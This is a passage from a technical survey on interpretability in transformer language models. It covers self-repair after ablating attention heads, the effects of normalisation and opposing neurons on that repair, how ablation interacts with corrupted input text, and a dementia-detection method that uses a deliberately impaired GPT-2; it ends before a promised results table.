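If the ablation brings the component's direct effect to about zero, self-repair is the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{DE}_c - \text{TE}_c$$

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to a token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.8, later components restored the other 1.2. If the logit falls by 3.0, later components lowered it by a further 1.0. The table adds two less obvious cases.

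| Direct effect | Fall in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Later components restored 60% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | Later components added damage |
| 2.0 | −0.3 | 2.3 | Later components restored more than the head had contributed |
| 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | The head worked only through later components |

A negative value, as in the last row, may mean that later components lost information they normally use, not that they malfunctioned. Self-repair is also a net figure, so a value of zero could mean that later components restored one logit and lost another.

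### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two effects in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They ablated one layer's whole attention output at the last position by replacing it with the output from 15 other prompts in turn.

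In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of the one in layer 20, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

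Feed-forward blocks contributed a second kind of repair. In the intact model, many late feed-forward blocks lower the logit of the leading token. When an attention block no longer raised that logit, the feed-forward blocks lowered it less.

For each layer, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later components and compared the total with the direct effect they had removed. The two were most closely related at layer 23, where the response of later components explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Explained variance measures how consistently the response scales with the loss, so if later components restored exactly 70% of the loss on every prompt, their response would explain 100% of the variance even though 30% of the loss remained.

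After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from later attention blocks, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from feed-forward blocks.

Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to repair themselves. This model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablates attention only at the last position. The layer profiles in earlier sections come from ablations at every position. Those ablations also damage the states that later heads copy from, so later layers may repair less of the damage.

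### Repair of single heads in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed one head instead of a whole attention block. To remove each head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on text from the Pile, a large training dataset, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models.

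Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. The measurements therefore cover, for each head, only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, later components compensated for the removal of many of the heads in the later layers of every model.

The repair was incomplete and inconsistent. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to how far the logit fell when the head was removed.

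Selecting tokens by direct effect suits heads that raise the correct token's logit themselves. It is less suited to heads that mainly supply information to later heads, because the tokens where such a head has a large direct effect may not be the tokens where it matters most.

### Normalisation as a source of repair

Some self-repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, and removing a head often shortens the stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For a head with no later components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

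$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation. Take a correct token with a logit of 15 and a head with a direct effect of 1.0. If $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 1.0 = −0.72. Normalisation has restored 0.28 of the lost logit.

For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a stable average, and they consider the figure rough.

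This repair increases the correct token's lead by less than it increases the token's logit, because normalisation also enlarges the logits of competing tokens. If the runner-up in the example has a logit of 12, the correct token's lead grows by only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. This helps explain why normalisation appears to matter less in experiments that measure the difference between two answers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute no more than 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation.

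### Neurons and heads that stop opposing the answer

Other repair comes from components that lower the correct answer's logit in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to that logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Because the head's direct effect was 1.0, 0.7 logits of damage seem to have been repaired, although the neuron only stopped subtracting.

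Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last feed-forward blocks of several models that restore part of a removed head's effect. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

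Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and in each found one or two feed-forward neurons that carried over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed their activation in steps. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron has its normal value. With $\lambda = -1$, it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

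$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.6$, the component contributes −0.5 logits in the intact model and +0.1 when the signal is gone, so it repairs 0.6 logits of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components changed almost linearly with $\lambda$, whereas the contribution of a backup component that switched on only once the signal was lost would stay level and then rise. They fitted a line to each component's contribution at three values of $\lambda$ and used it to predict the contribution at two intermediate values, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention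 heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

These experiments cover one judgement at one position in the larger models and one sentence type in GPT-2, and the components came from a list of those clearly connected to words about truth. The results strongly support standing opposition as a mechanism of self-repair, but they do not show that it accounts for all self-repair.

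The same scale exposes a weakness in ordinary ablation. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one, fixing the activation at $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so their mean is $m = 3$, and let $\lambda$ multiply an activation's difference from $m$. On the true statement, zero ablation sets $\lambda = -3$, far beyond the false statement's value of $-1$. On the false statement, it sets $\lambda = +3$, which triples the original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives $\lambda$ near 0 on average, but $\lambda$ can be far from 0 for pairs whose activations differ little. Measured self-repair can therefore differ between two experiments because they changed the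 signal by different amounts.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured opposition and other responses separately. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name, while suppressor heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to produce. The researchers zeroed copying heads and split the loss in the right name's lead over the wrong one:

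$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that was removed, and $H$ is the drop that remains at the output. $R$ is the part restored because suppressor heads subtract less, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Suppressor heads supplied 0.32 of this and other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 is consistent with the opposition account, because those components may include neurons that stopped opposing the answer.

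The researchers then compared six Pythia models by removing enough heads from each to reduce direct contribution by 0.5 logits. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from all sources | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall that remains | −0.05 | 0.38 |

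Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, restored slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B, which has 36, restored about a quarter of its loss. Having more layers evidently does not guarantee more repair. The comparison is fair in one respect, because 0.5 logits is 11% to 13% of the right name's lead in both models. However, the smaller model had more suppression to release, and its other heads also compensated for more of the remaining loss.

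Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in another model family, OPT. They also found repair when they degraded heads instead of removing them. Reducing the numerical precision of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M, with deliberately poor settings, lowered the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the output by only 0.54. These results all come from one simple copying task, so the trend may not hold for other abilities.

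Training can also change repair within a single model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as researchers fine-tuned the model on this kind of sentence, repair of one name-copying head grew roughly linearly, then shifted abruptly.

### Why a model would repair itself

No ordinary input removes an attention head, so models are never trained to handle that exact fault. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that updates during training might occasionally break a component, which would favour models that still work after such failures.

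Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a provisional prediction and many layers reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the task is still undone when the stream reaches a later head that can also copy names. One piece of evidence is that later heads begin to copy names when given the stream that an earlier group of name-copying heads normally receives. Another is that a head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as though the task were already complete.

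The hypothesis does not fit every head. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue a repeated sequence seem to get little repair, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Their normalisation result also shows that some repair is only a by-product of arithmetic.

### Early breakage and late repair

How later layers respond to an ablation depends strongly on the ablation's depth. In Chinchilla, ablations in early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Ablations in the upper-middle layers had sizeable direct effects, which later components largely offset. In the last few layers, the total effect was close to the direct effect because few later components remained to respond.

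Rushing and Nanda also report repair in the later layers. They mention the opposite case, in which later components perform worse, and call it downstream breakage, but they do not study it. The evidence for early breakage in logits therefore comes mainly from one model.

Part of this split follows from how self-repair is defined. An early head mostly writes information that later components use, and little of its output affects the logits directly through the unembedding matrix. If its direct effect is zero, self-repair can be positive only if removing the head raises the correct token's logit. To detect repair in early layers, researchers have to measure something other than that logit.

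In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors averaged about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

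They then scaled a layer's output up or down before passing it to the next layer. Doubling the output strengthened the next layer's opposition to it. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing vector and partly replaced it. This replacement was strongest in the early layers, where logit measurements suggest breakage.

The two results are compatible because a layer can replace part of a missing vector without restoring the part that the answer depends on, and cosine similarity measures only direction, not how much of the vector returns. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a whole layer's output creates states that never occur in normal use. GPT-2 repairs itself without showing this reversal between neighbouring layers, so the reversal cannot be the only source of repair.

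### Damage that disappears before the last layer

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked the effects of damage through successive layers by measuring how well a model distinguishes the senses of a word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". At each layer, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the word in two sentences and tested how well it predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were. They measured the fit with $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

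In Pythia-14M, which has 6 layers and 24 heads, two heads in layer 3 attended especially to the word that settles the meaning. Rivière and Trott zeroed these heads' query and key matrices, which leaves the heads active but unselective, and did the same to the other two heads in layer 3 for comparison. Zeroing the first pair harmed the vectors most in layer 3 itself, where the intact model reached its best $R^2$ of 0.15, and less in later layers. Averaged over training, it lowered $R^2$ in layer 3 by about 0.03 more than zeroing the comparison heads did.

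One experiment damaged six heads in the first six layers of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 384 heads, and compared them with six others from the same layers. The difference was clearest in the first twelve layers, and by the end of training it had disappeared from the final layers. Averaged over all layers, it was only about 0.001.

The effect of removing a head can fade in later layers for reasons other than repair. A model's last layers prepare the next token, so they may represent the current word's meaning less clearly even when no head is missing. This could explain the result in Pythia-14M, but it is unlikely to explain the one in Pythia-410M, because the intact model's last layer was its best.

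For Pythia-410M, two explanations remain. Later heads may have changed their output in response to the damage (self-repair), or they may always have collected the same information by another route (duplication). Recording each later head's output before and after the ablation would distinguish the two, because some outputs should shift towards the missing information under self-repair but stay the same under simple duplication.

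### From the most sensitive layer to the site of the computation

Suppose a layer profile shows that removing a quarter of a layer's heads does the most damage in layer 2 of 16. It is tempting to conclude that the model's computation is concentrated there. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Later layers respond in the same way to a fault from any depth.
2. The damage comes from losing information about the current text.
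3. Heads contribute little wherever their removal does little damage.
4. The layer that the model most depends on is the layer that works out or holds the answer.

The first premise is doubtful because an early fault passes through more layers than a late one. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 5%, a fault in layer 2 would grow by a factor of $1.05^{14} \approx 2.0$ and one in layer 12 by $1.05^{4} \approx 1.2$. The fault in layer 2 would then do more damage than one of the same initial size in layer 12, even if the heads in both layers were equally useful.

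One argument for the premise is the shape of measured profiles. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer made performance collapse, deleting middle layers did little harm, and deleting layers at the end did harm again in Pythia. Steady growth alone cannot produce that shape, because it would make the damage decline smoothly with depth, though it may exaggerate the damage from early deletions.

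An experimenter could test this by adding random vectors to the residual stream at each layer, matched in length to the outputs of the removed heads. If the random vectors gave the same profile as head removal, the profile would reflect the sensitivity of later layers and say little about the heads. Random directions may disturb a model less than meaningful ones, so a second test is useful. The experimenter withholds a head's output from the layers up to layer $k$ and then adds it back:

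$$x^{k} \leftarrow \tilde{x}^{k} + a^{l,h}$$

Here $\tilde{x}^k$ is the damaged residual stream after layer $k$. Repeating this for every $k$ shows which layers depend on the head's output. A sudden rise in damage at one value of $k$ would mean that layer $k$ uses the output for something essential. A slow, steady rise would be consistent with the fault growing gradually.

### Constants that later layers depend on

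The second premise fails if a head supplies the same vector for every text, as Ryu's first-layer head in GPT-2 may do.

Later layers use the constant part of a head's output, so it does contribute to how the model works. But a fixed vector could do the same job, so damage from removing it does not show where the model processes the text. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurements with mean ablation, which keeps the constant part, shows whether the peak depends on anything else.

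### Late contributions that look small

Self-repair undermines the third premise. For example, a late head might contribute 2.0 logits directly, while an early head contributes nothing directly. If later components restore 70% of the late head's contribution, removing it lowers the logit by 0.6. If removing the early head lowers the logit by 0.9, the early head looks more important, and a profile of such heads would show larger effects in the early layers.

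Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair rarely changes which components an experimenter identifies as important, because a few matter far more than the rest. If repair reduces a head's measured effect from 2.0 to 0.6, the head still stands out from one at 0.05. This argument works well for finding important heads within a layer but less well for comparing layers, because the share of the effect that later layers restore changes with depth.

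Ablation can measure a head's importance correctly even when a later neuron counteracts the head. If a head adds 1.0 to the output and the neuron always cancels 0.7 of it, the intact model gains only 0.3 from the head, and ablating the head removes that same 0.3. The head's direct effect, 1.0, overstates its importance. Ablation understates a head's role only if a component that was inactive takes over when the head is gone.

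An experimenter can distinguish true backups from opposing components by weakening the head in steps and watching how later components respond. An opposing component starts with a negative contribution that shrinks in proportion to the head's output, while a true backup's contribution starts near zero and grows. Holding the responding components at their outputs from the intact model then shows how much their responses protect the prediction. Gupta and colleagues did this with selected heads in the Pythia models and found that the responses still reduced the damage at every model size.

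Ablating a head can leave it unclear which layer performs a computation. If a late head performs it in the intact model and a head in a different layer performs it after the ablation, either layer can do it. McGrath and colleagues raise as an open question which component the computation should be attributed to.

### Being needed and holding the information

The fourth premise wrongly assumes that if an answer depends on a head, the head's output contains that answer. A first-layer head might join "Hon", "us" and "Wagner" into one name. Removing it could prevent the model from answering "baseball", even if a much later layer supplies the sport.

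A defender of the premise can answer that information the model doesn't use is irrelevant, and that dependence is the better sign of what takes part in a computation. The model's dependence on the first-layer head shows that the head takes part, but not that the computation is concentrated in that layer, because the model also needs the layer that supplies the sport.

Replacing a layer's output with its output on another prompt can help show what the layer contributes. If the model then gives the other prompt's answer, such as "football" for the baseball player Honus Wagner, the layer's output carried information about the sport or the person. If the model becomes uncertain regardless of which prompt the replacement came from, the layer more likely supplied something general that the answer requires. The experimenter therefore has to record which wrong answer the model gives, as well as how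 much less likely the right one becomes.

The positions that hold the information matter as well as the layer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced these positions by corrupting part of a prompt and then restoring the model's internal states to their clean-prompt values, one group of positions at a time. They began with a 10-layer model without feed-forward blocks that they had trained on number sequences. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth and fifth layers, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the last position. Pretrained models showed the same shift at depths that varied with the task.

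The information needed for the answer was therefore present at every stage, but in different positions. A head-removal profile gives only one number per layer, so it can show that a layer is necessary for moving the information, but not where the information was before or after.

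## Giving damaged text to a model with heads removed

Garg and Beck corrupted the prompt in their tracing experiment but removed no heads, while most of the ablation experiments damaged the model and gave it clean text. An experimenter has to combine the two kinds of damage to find out whether a layer's heads help the model cope with corrupted text.

### Four measurements for each layer

The design has four conditions, or cells, and the experimenter measures the average loss in each:

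| | Intact model | Heads ablated in layer $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | $L_C$ | $L_C^{\,l}$ |
| Degraded text | $L_D$ | $L_D^{\,l}$ |

The interaction is the damage that the ablation does on degraded text minus the damage it does on clean text:

$$I_l = \big(L_D^{\,l} - L_D\big) - \big(L_C^{\,l} - L_C\big)$$

Suppose removing a quarter of layer 3's heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats on clean text and by 0.50 nats on text with typing errors. The interaction $I_3$ is the difference between these increases, +0.20 nats. Repeating the two ablated measurements at every layer gives a profile of $I_l$ against relative depth. This profile shows where corruption changes how much the model depends on its heads, whereas an ordinary layer profile shows only where the model depends on them.

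Heads that repair the input, such as a head that joins the fragments of a misspelled word, should produce a positive interaction. A negative interaction can arise when corruption has already made a head useless. If a head copies a name from earlier in the text and typing errors have made the name unrecognisable, removing the head barely harms the model's performance. One layer can contain both kinds of head, and their effects can cancel, so an interaction near zero doesn't prove that the layer is unaffected by corruption.

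Corruption may also change how much removing heads hurts performance, whichever heads are removed. A study claiming that particular heads handle corrupted text therefore needs to remove a matched random set as a control and calculate the interaction between corruption and removal for both sets.

### How the scale can reverse the result

The sign of an interaction can depend on whether the experimenter measures perplexity or loss. For example, if an ablation raises perplexity from 20 to 40 on clean text and from 60 to 90 on degraded text, the increase in perplexity is larger on degraded text (30 versus 20), but the increase in loss is smaller (0.41 versus 0.69 nats).

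| | Clean text | Degraded text | Gap in perplexity | Gap in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1.10 |
| Ablated model | 40 | 90 | 50 | 0.81 |

The ablation widens the perplexity gap between clean and degraded text by 10 points but narrows the loss gap by 0.29 nats, so it seems to make the model more sensitive to corruption by the first measure and less sensitive by the second. It adds more perplexity on degraded text than on clean text (30 points against 20), but multiplies perplexity by a smaller factor (1.5 against 2).

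Loss is usually a better measure than perplexity, because perplexity exaggerates damage on text that starts with a higher loss. A zero interaction in loss means the ablation shrinks the probability of the correct tokens by the same typical factor on clean and damaged text.

Some results hold on any scale that keeps the values in the same order. If an ablation takes clean text from 20 to 70 and degraded text from 60 to 65, it harms performance more on clean text on every such scale, because the range from 60 to 65 lies inside the range from 20 to 70. A positive interaction is harder to establish this way, because degraded text starts with the higher loss and its range therefore cannot contain the clean text's range. The interaction is then positive on every scale only if the ablation does no harm on clean text.

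### Which tokens to score

The result also depends on which tokens the experimenter scores. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 encyclopedia passages with six kinds of corruption. The table shows the model's average loss in nats. On clean text, the loss was 3.92.

| Corruption | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
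| Keyboard typing errors | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens within a window | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

When half the tokens are replaced at random, the loss comes close to the 10.82 nats of a model that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. But half of the tokens the model has to predict are also random, so much of this loss would remain even if it predicted the others perfectly.

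With random characters, the loss is lower at 50% corruption than at 30%, although the model's generated text differs more from its output on the clean passage. Changing characters also changes how the tokenizer divides the text, so the averages at the two levels cover different tokens.

A simple remedy is to corrupt only the beginning of each passage and score the same unaltered continuation in all four cells. The corruption can then affect the score only through the context.

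The percentage of altered tokens is a poor measure of how severe the corruption is. When Chan and colleagues used gradients to choose the replacement tokens that would raise the loss most, those tokens did more damage than random replacements at the same positions. Comparisons between models or layers therefore require the same corrupted passages, not just the same corruption rate.

### Dementia speech and an impaired GPT-2

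An early experiment with all four cells used speech from people with dementia as the degraded text. In *GPT-D*, Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect dementia without training a model on the few available transcripts. They paired GPT-2 small with a deliberately damaged copy, also called GPT-D, and compared how well the two predicted each person's speech.

To make the copy, they set half of each head's value parameters to zero. Each head in this 12-layer model has 64 value coordinates, so 32 of them remained. The heads still attended to the same positions in the first damaged layer, but copied less from them. They damaged the layers in three ways:

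- one layer at a time, which gives 12 patterns;
- cumulatively from the bottom, starting with layer 0 and adding one layer at each step, which gives another 12;
- in every possible combination, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns, including the intact model.

For each person, they divided the intact model's perplexity by the damaged model's. The logarithm of this ratio is the rise in loss with its sign reversed:

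$$\ln\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ablated}}} = L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{ablated}}$$

A higher ratio means the ablation did less harm. The difference in average log ratio between people with and without dementia is therefore the interaction in loss, again with its sign reversed.

Li and colleagues found higher ratios for speakers with more severe impairment, so the interaction was negative. They attribute this to damaged attention making the model less able to use context. Text generated by the damaged model supports this explanation. With layers 0 to 8 damaged, the model used more common words than the intact model and repeated itself more, with distinct words falling from 72% to 50% of all words. Speech with dementia has similar features, so damage that makes a model rely on common words worsens its predictions of that speech less.

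#### Accuracy on three datasets

The AUC measures how well the ratio separated the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with dementia scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so a score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. DementiaBank and ADReSS, a balanced subset of it, contain descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture. The Carolinas collection contains conversations.

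| Dataset | Best single layer | Cumulative patterns, cross-validated | All combinations, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS (156 people) | 0.70 (layer 8) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| DementiaBank (268 people) | 0.66 (layer 8) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Carolinas (282 people) | 0.71 (layer 7) | 0.72 | 0.77 |

In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly choose a pattern on four-fifths of the people and test it on the rest. The result that attracted the most attention instead used the standard ADReSS split, with 108 people for choosing the pattern and 48 for testing it. Damaging layers 0 to 8 gave a test AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 85% (41 of 48 people). The best of the 4,096 combinations did no better, with an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 75%.

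#### How far the search could inflate the result

Searching thousands of patterns on 108 people can produce a high AUC by luck. The AUC of a pattern with no predictive value has a standard deviation of about 0.056 in a sample of this size, so the best of 4,096 independent patterns of this kind would reach about 0.70. The real patterns overlap heavily, so luck would inflate the best AUC by less.

The 0.89 avoids this problem because it was measured on a separate test group, but that group has only 48 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.99. The cross-validated figure of about 0.80 is a safer estimate. Trying all combinations was little better than using the 12 cumulative patterns, except perhaps on the conversations.

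Before this search, Li and colleagues compared damage of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and found that zeroing the first half of the columns worked better than zeroing random ones. The second finding is odd because training treats a head's value coordinates alike, so the first 32 should be no different, on average, from a random 32. The advantage could be due to luck, or to a mask over the first half of the whole layer's value matrix, which would remove six heads completely and leave six untouched.

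Transfer to new data is better evidence that the effect is real. The pattern chosen on ADReSS picture descriptions had an AUC of 0.77 on the Carolinas conversations, compared with 0.64 for a BERT model trained on the same descriptions. The cumulative pattern chosen on the conversations had an AUC of 0.70 on ADReSS.

The experiment provides much less evidence about depth. The best cumulative pattern ended at layer 8 on ADReSS, layer 4 on DementiaBank and layer 2 on the conversations, and every cumulative pattern except the single-layer one damages several layers at once. When layers were damaged individually, layers 7 and 8 gave the best results, but those results were weak.

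Dementia speech is also only loosely a degraded version of healthy speech, because speakers with and without dementia said different things. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by using six versions of one picture description, in which other researchers had replaced nouns and verbs with more common words to simulate worsening disease. The perplexity ratio rose in steps with simulated severity when Li and colleagues damaged the model's attention, but damaging the embeddings had little effect.

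#### Later work with paired models

In *Too Big to Fail*, Li and colleagues extended the method to larger GPT-2 models and found that these needed a larger share of heads masked. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models*, Xiao, Christensen and Goetze (2025) dropped ablation and instead trained one copy of a model on speech from people with dementia and another on speech from healthy people, then compared the two copies' perplexities.

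Their results show that the choice of scale matters. On the ADReSS test set, 50 pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 79.9% accuracy with a score based on raw perplexity differences and 86.2% with a normalised difference in log perplexity. For the larger Mistral-7B, the figures were 86.0% and 86.4%. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between Mistral pairs that differed only in their random training seed, which is another reason to be cautious about a single result on 48 people.

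Peled-Cohen and Reichart (2025), who reviewed over 240 papers on dementia and language technology, list artificially degraded language models among the unexplored directions.

### Corrupted text and single heads in GPT-2

*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a small single-author study by emilyzfliu from May 2026, examined the internals of GPT-2 small as its input text became more corrupted. emilyzfliu altered 128-token passages by replacing tokens at random, replacing characters at random, or shuffling the tokens within a window.

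The study measured drift using the cosine similarity between the model's internal state at each position and its state on the clean passage. With replaced or shuffled tokens, similarity began at about 0.95 in the early layers under light corruption and fell most in the middle and late layers. The drop for replaced tokens was especially clear around layers 6 and 7. With replaced characters, similarity was already about 0.7 in the early layers, probably because the tokenizer had divided the text differently. At 50% corruption, similarity was 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffled tokens and 0.60 to 0.70 for replaced tokens.

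Drift does not always indicate damage, since the state at a replaced token ought to change when the word does. The average also includes positions before the first corrupted token, where a decoder-only model's state cannot change. The comparison is weaker still for changed characters, because the same position in the two passages may hold different pieces of text. Averaging separately over the unaltered tokens after the corruption would show more clearly how far its effects spread.

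The study also measured attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many positions and low when it concentrates on a few:

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Shuffling made many heads spread their attention more widely, while random characters more often made attention concentrate. Random tokens had mixed effects.

The final experiment ablated, one at a time, the heads whose entropy changed most. It measured output divergence, the share of edits needed to turn one generated text into another, and calculated

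$$\text{gap reduction} = 100 \times \frac{D_o - D_a}{D_o}$$

where $D_o$ is the divergence that corruption causes in the intact model and $D_a$ is the divergence after ablating head $a$. A positive value means that removing the head brought the output closer to the clean baseline.

With random characters, removing heads 7 and 11 in the last layer substantially reduced the divergence, so emilyzfliu calls them propagators of the fault. With shuffled tokens, most removals increased the divergence, and two heads qualified as compensators. With random tokens, every tested head fell below the threshold for a propagator, and most had almost no effect.

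The formula does not subtract the ablation's effect on clean text. A head that matters equally on all text could therefore look like a compensator, because removing it would change the output on corrupted text too. To correct this, one would compare the ablated model's output on corrupted text with the same ablated model's output on clean text:

$$D\big(\text{ablated, clean};\ \text{ablated, corrupted}\big) - D\big(\text{intact, clean};\ \text{intact, corrupted}\big)$$

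The threshold for calling a head a propagator or compensator is also low, at 0.15%. If the original divergence is 0.58, a change of less than 0.001 is enough. The evidence for the two last-layer heads is more convincing than for heads near the threshold because their effects are large, but the role of these two heads is also uncertain without the missing clean-text measurement.

### Attention entropy and questions about tables

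Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, linked changes in entropy to wrong answers in a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model questions about Wikipedia tables after swapping rows or columns, or transposing the table, which changed the layout but kept the information.

Across five such rearrangements, accuracy tended to fall more when average attention entropy changed more. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.037. Bhandari and colleagues repeated the calculation by layer and found the highest correlation in the middle layers.

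Five points are little evidence for a conclusion about depth. A correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. Of the 120 possible rankings, 10 have a correlation of at least 0.90 in magnitude with a given ranking, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. The reported value matches an approximation that is unreliable with so few points. If all 1,024 heads in the model had unrelated entropy changes, about 85 would still reach a correlation this strong.

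Bhandari and colleagues found positive correlations in nearly all of 18 combinations of models and datasets, which makes the link more believable, but they did not ablate any heads. A severe rearrangement might both spread attention and cause wrong answers, without the spread causing the errors. Ablating middle-layer heads on both original and rearranged tables would test whether those heads contribute to the errors.

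### Typo heads in ten language models

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment with all four cells. It tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan".

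Each typing error was a random letter or digit inserted into an important word of the definition, so that "young" might become "youneg". The insertion can also split the word into more tokens, so a third version of each definition was spelled correctly but split into the same number of tokens as the misspelled version.

They looked for "typo heads" by measuring how concentrated each head's attention was. If $s_h$ is the head's average KL divergence from uniform attention, adjusted for text length, the score is

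$$\Delta_h = s_h^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_h^{\text{clean}},\, s_h^{\text{split}}\big)$$

A large negative score means that a typing error makes the head spread its attention more widely than the extra tokens alone would explain. Most of the strongest responses were negative. Tsuji and colleagues ablated the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores in either direction together, then did the same with an equal number of random heads.

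The table shows the five models that could still do the task reasonably often after at least one ablation. The interaction is calculated from their accuracy figures, and a positive value again means that the ablation did more harm on text with an error than on text without one.

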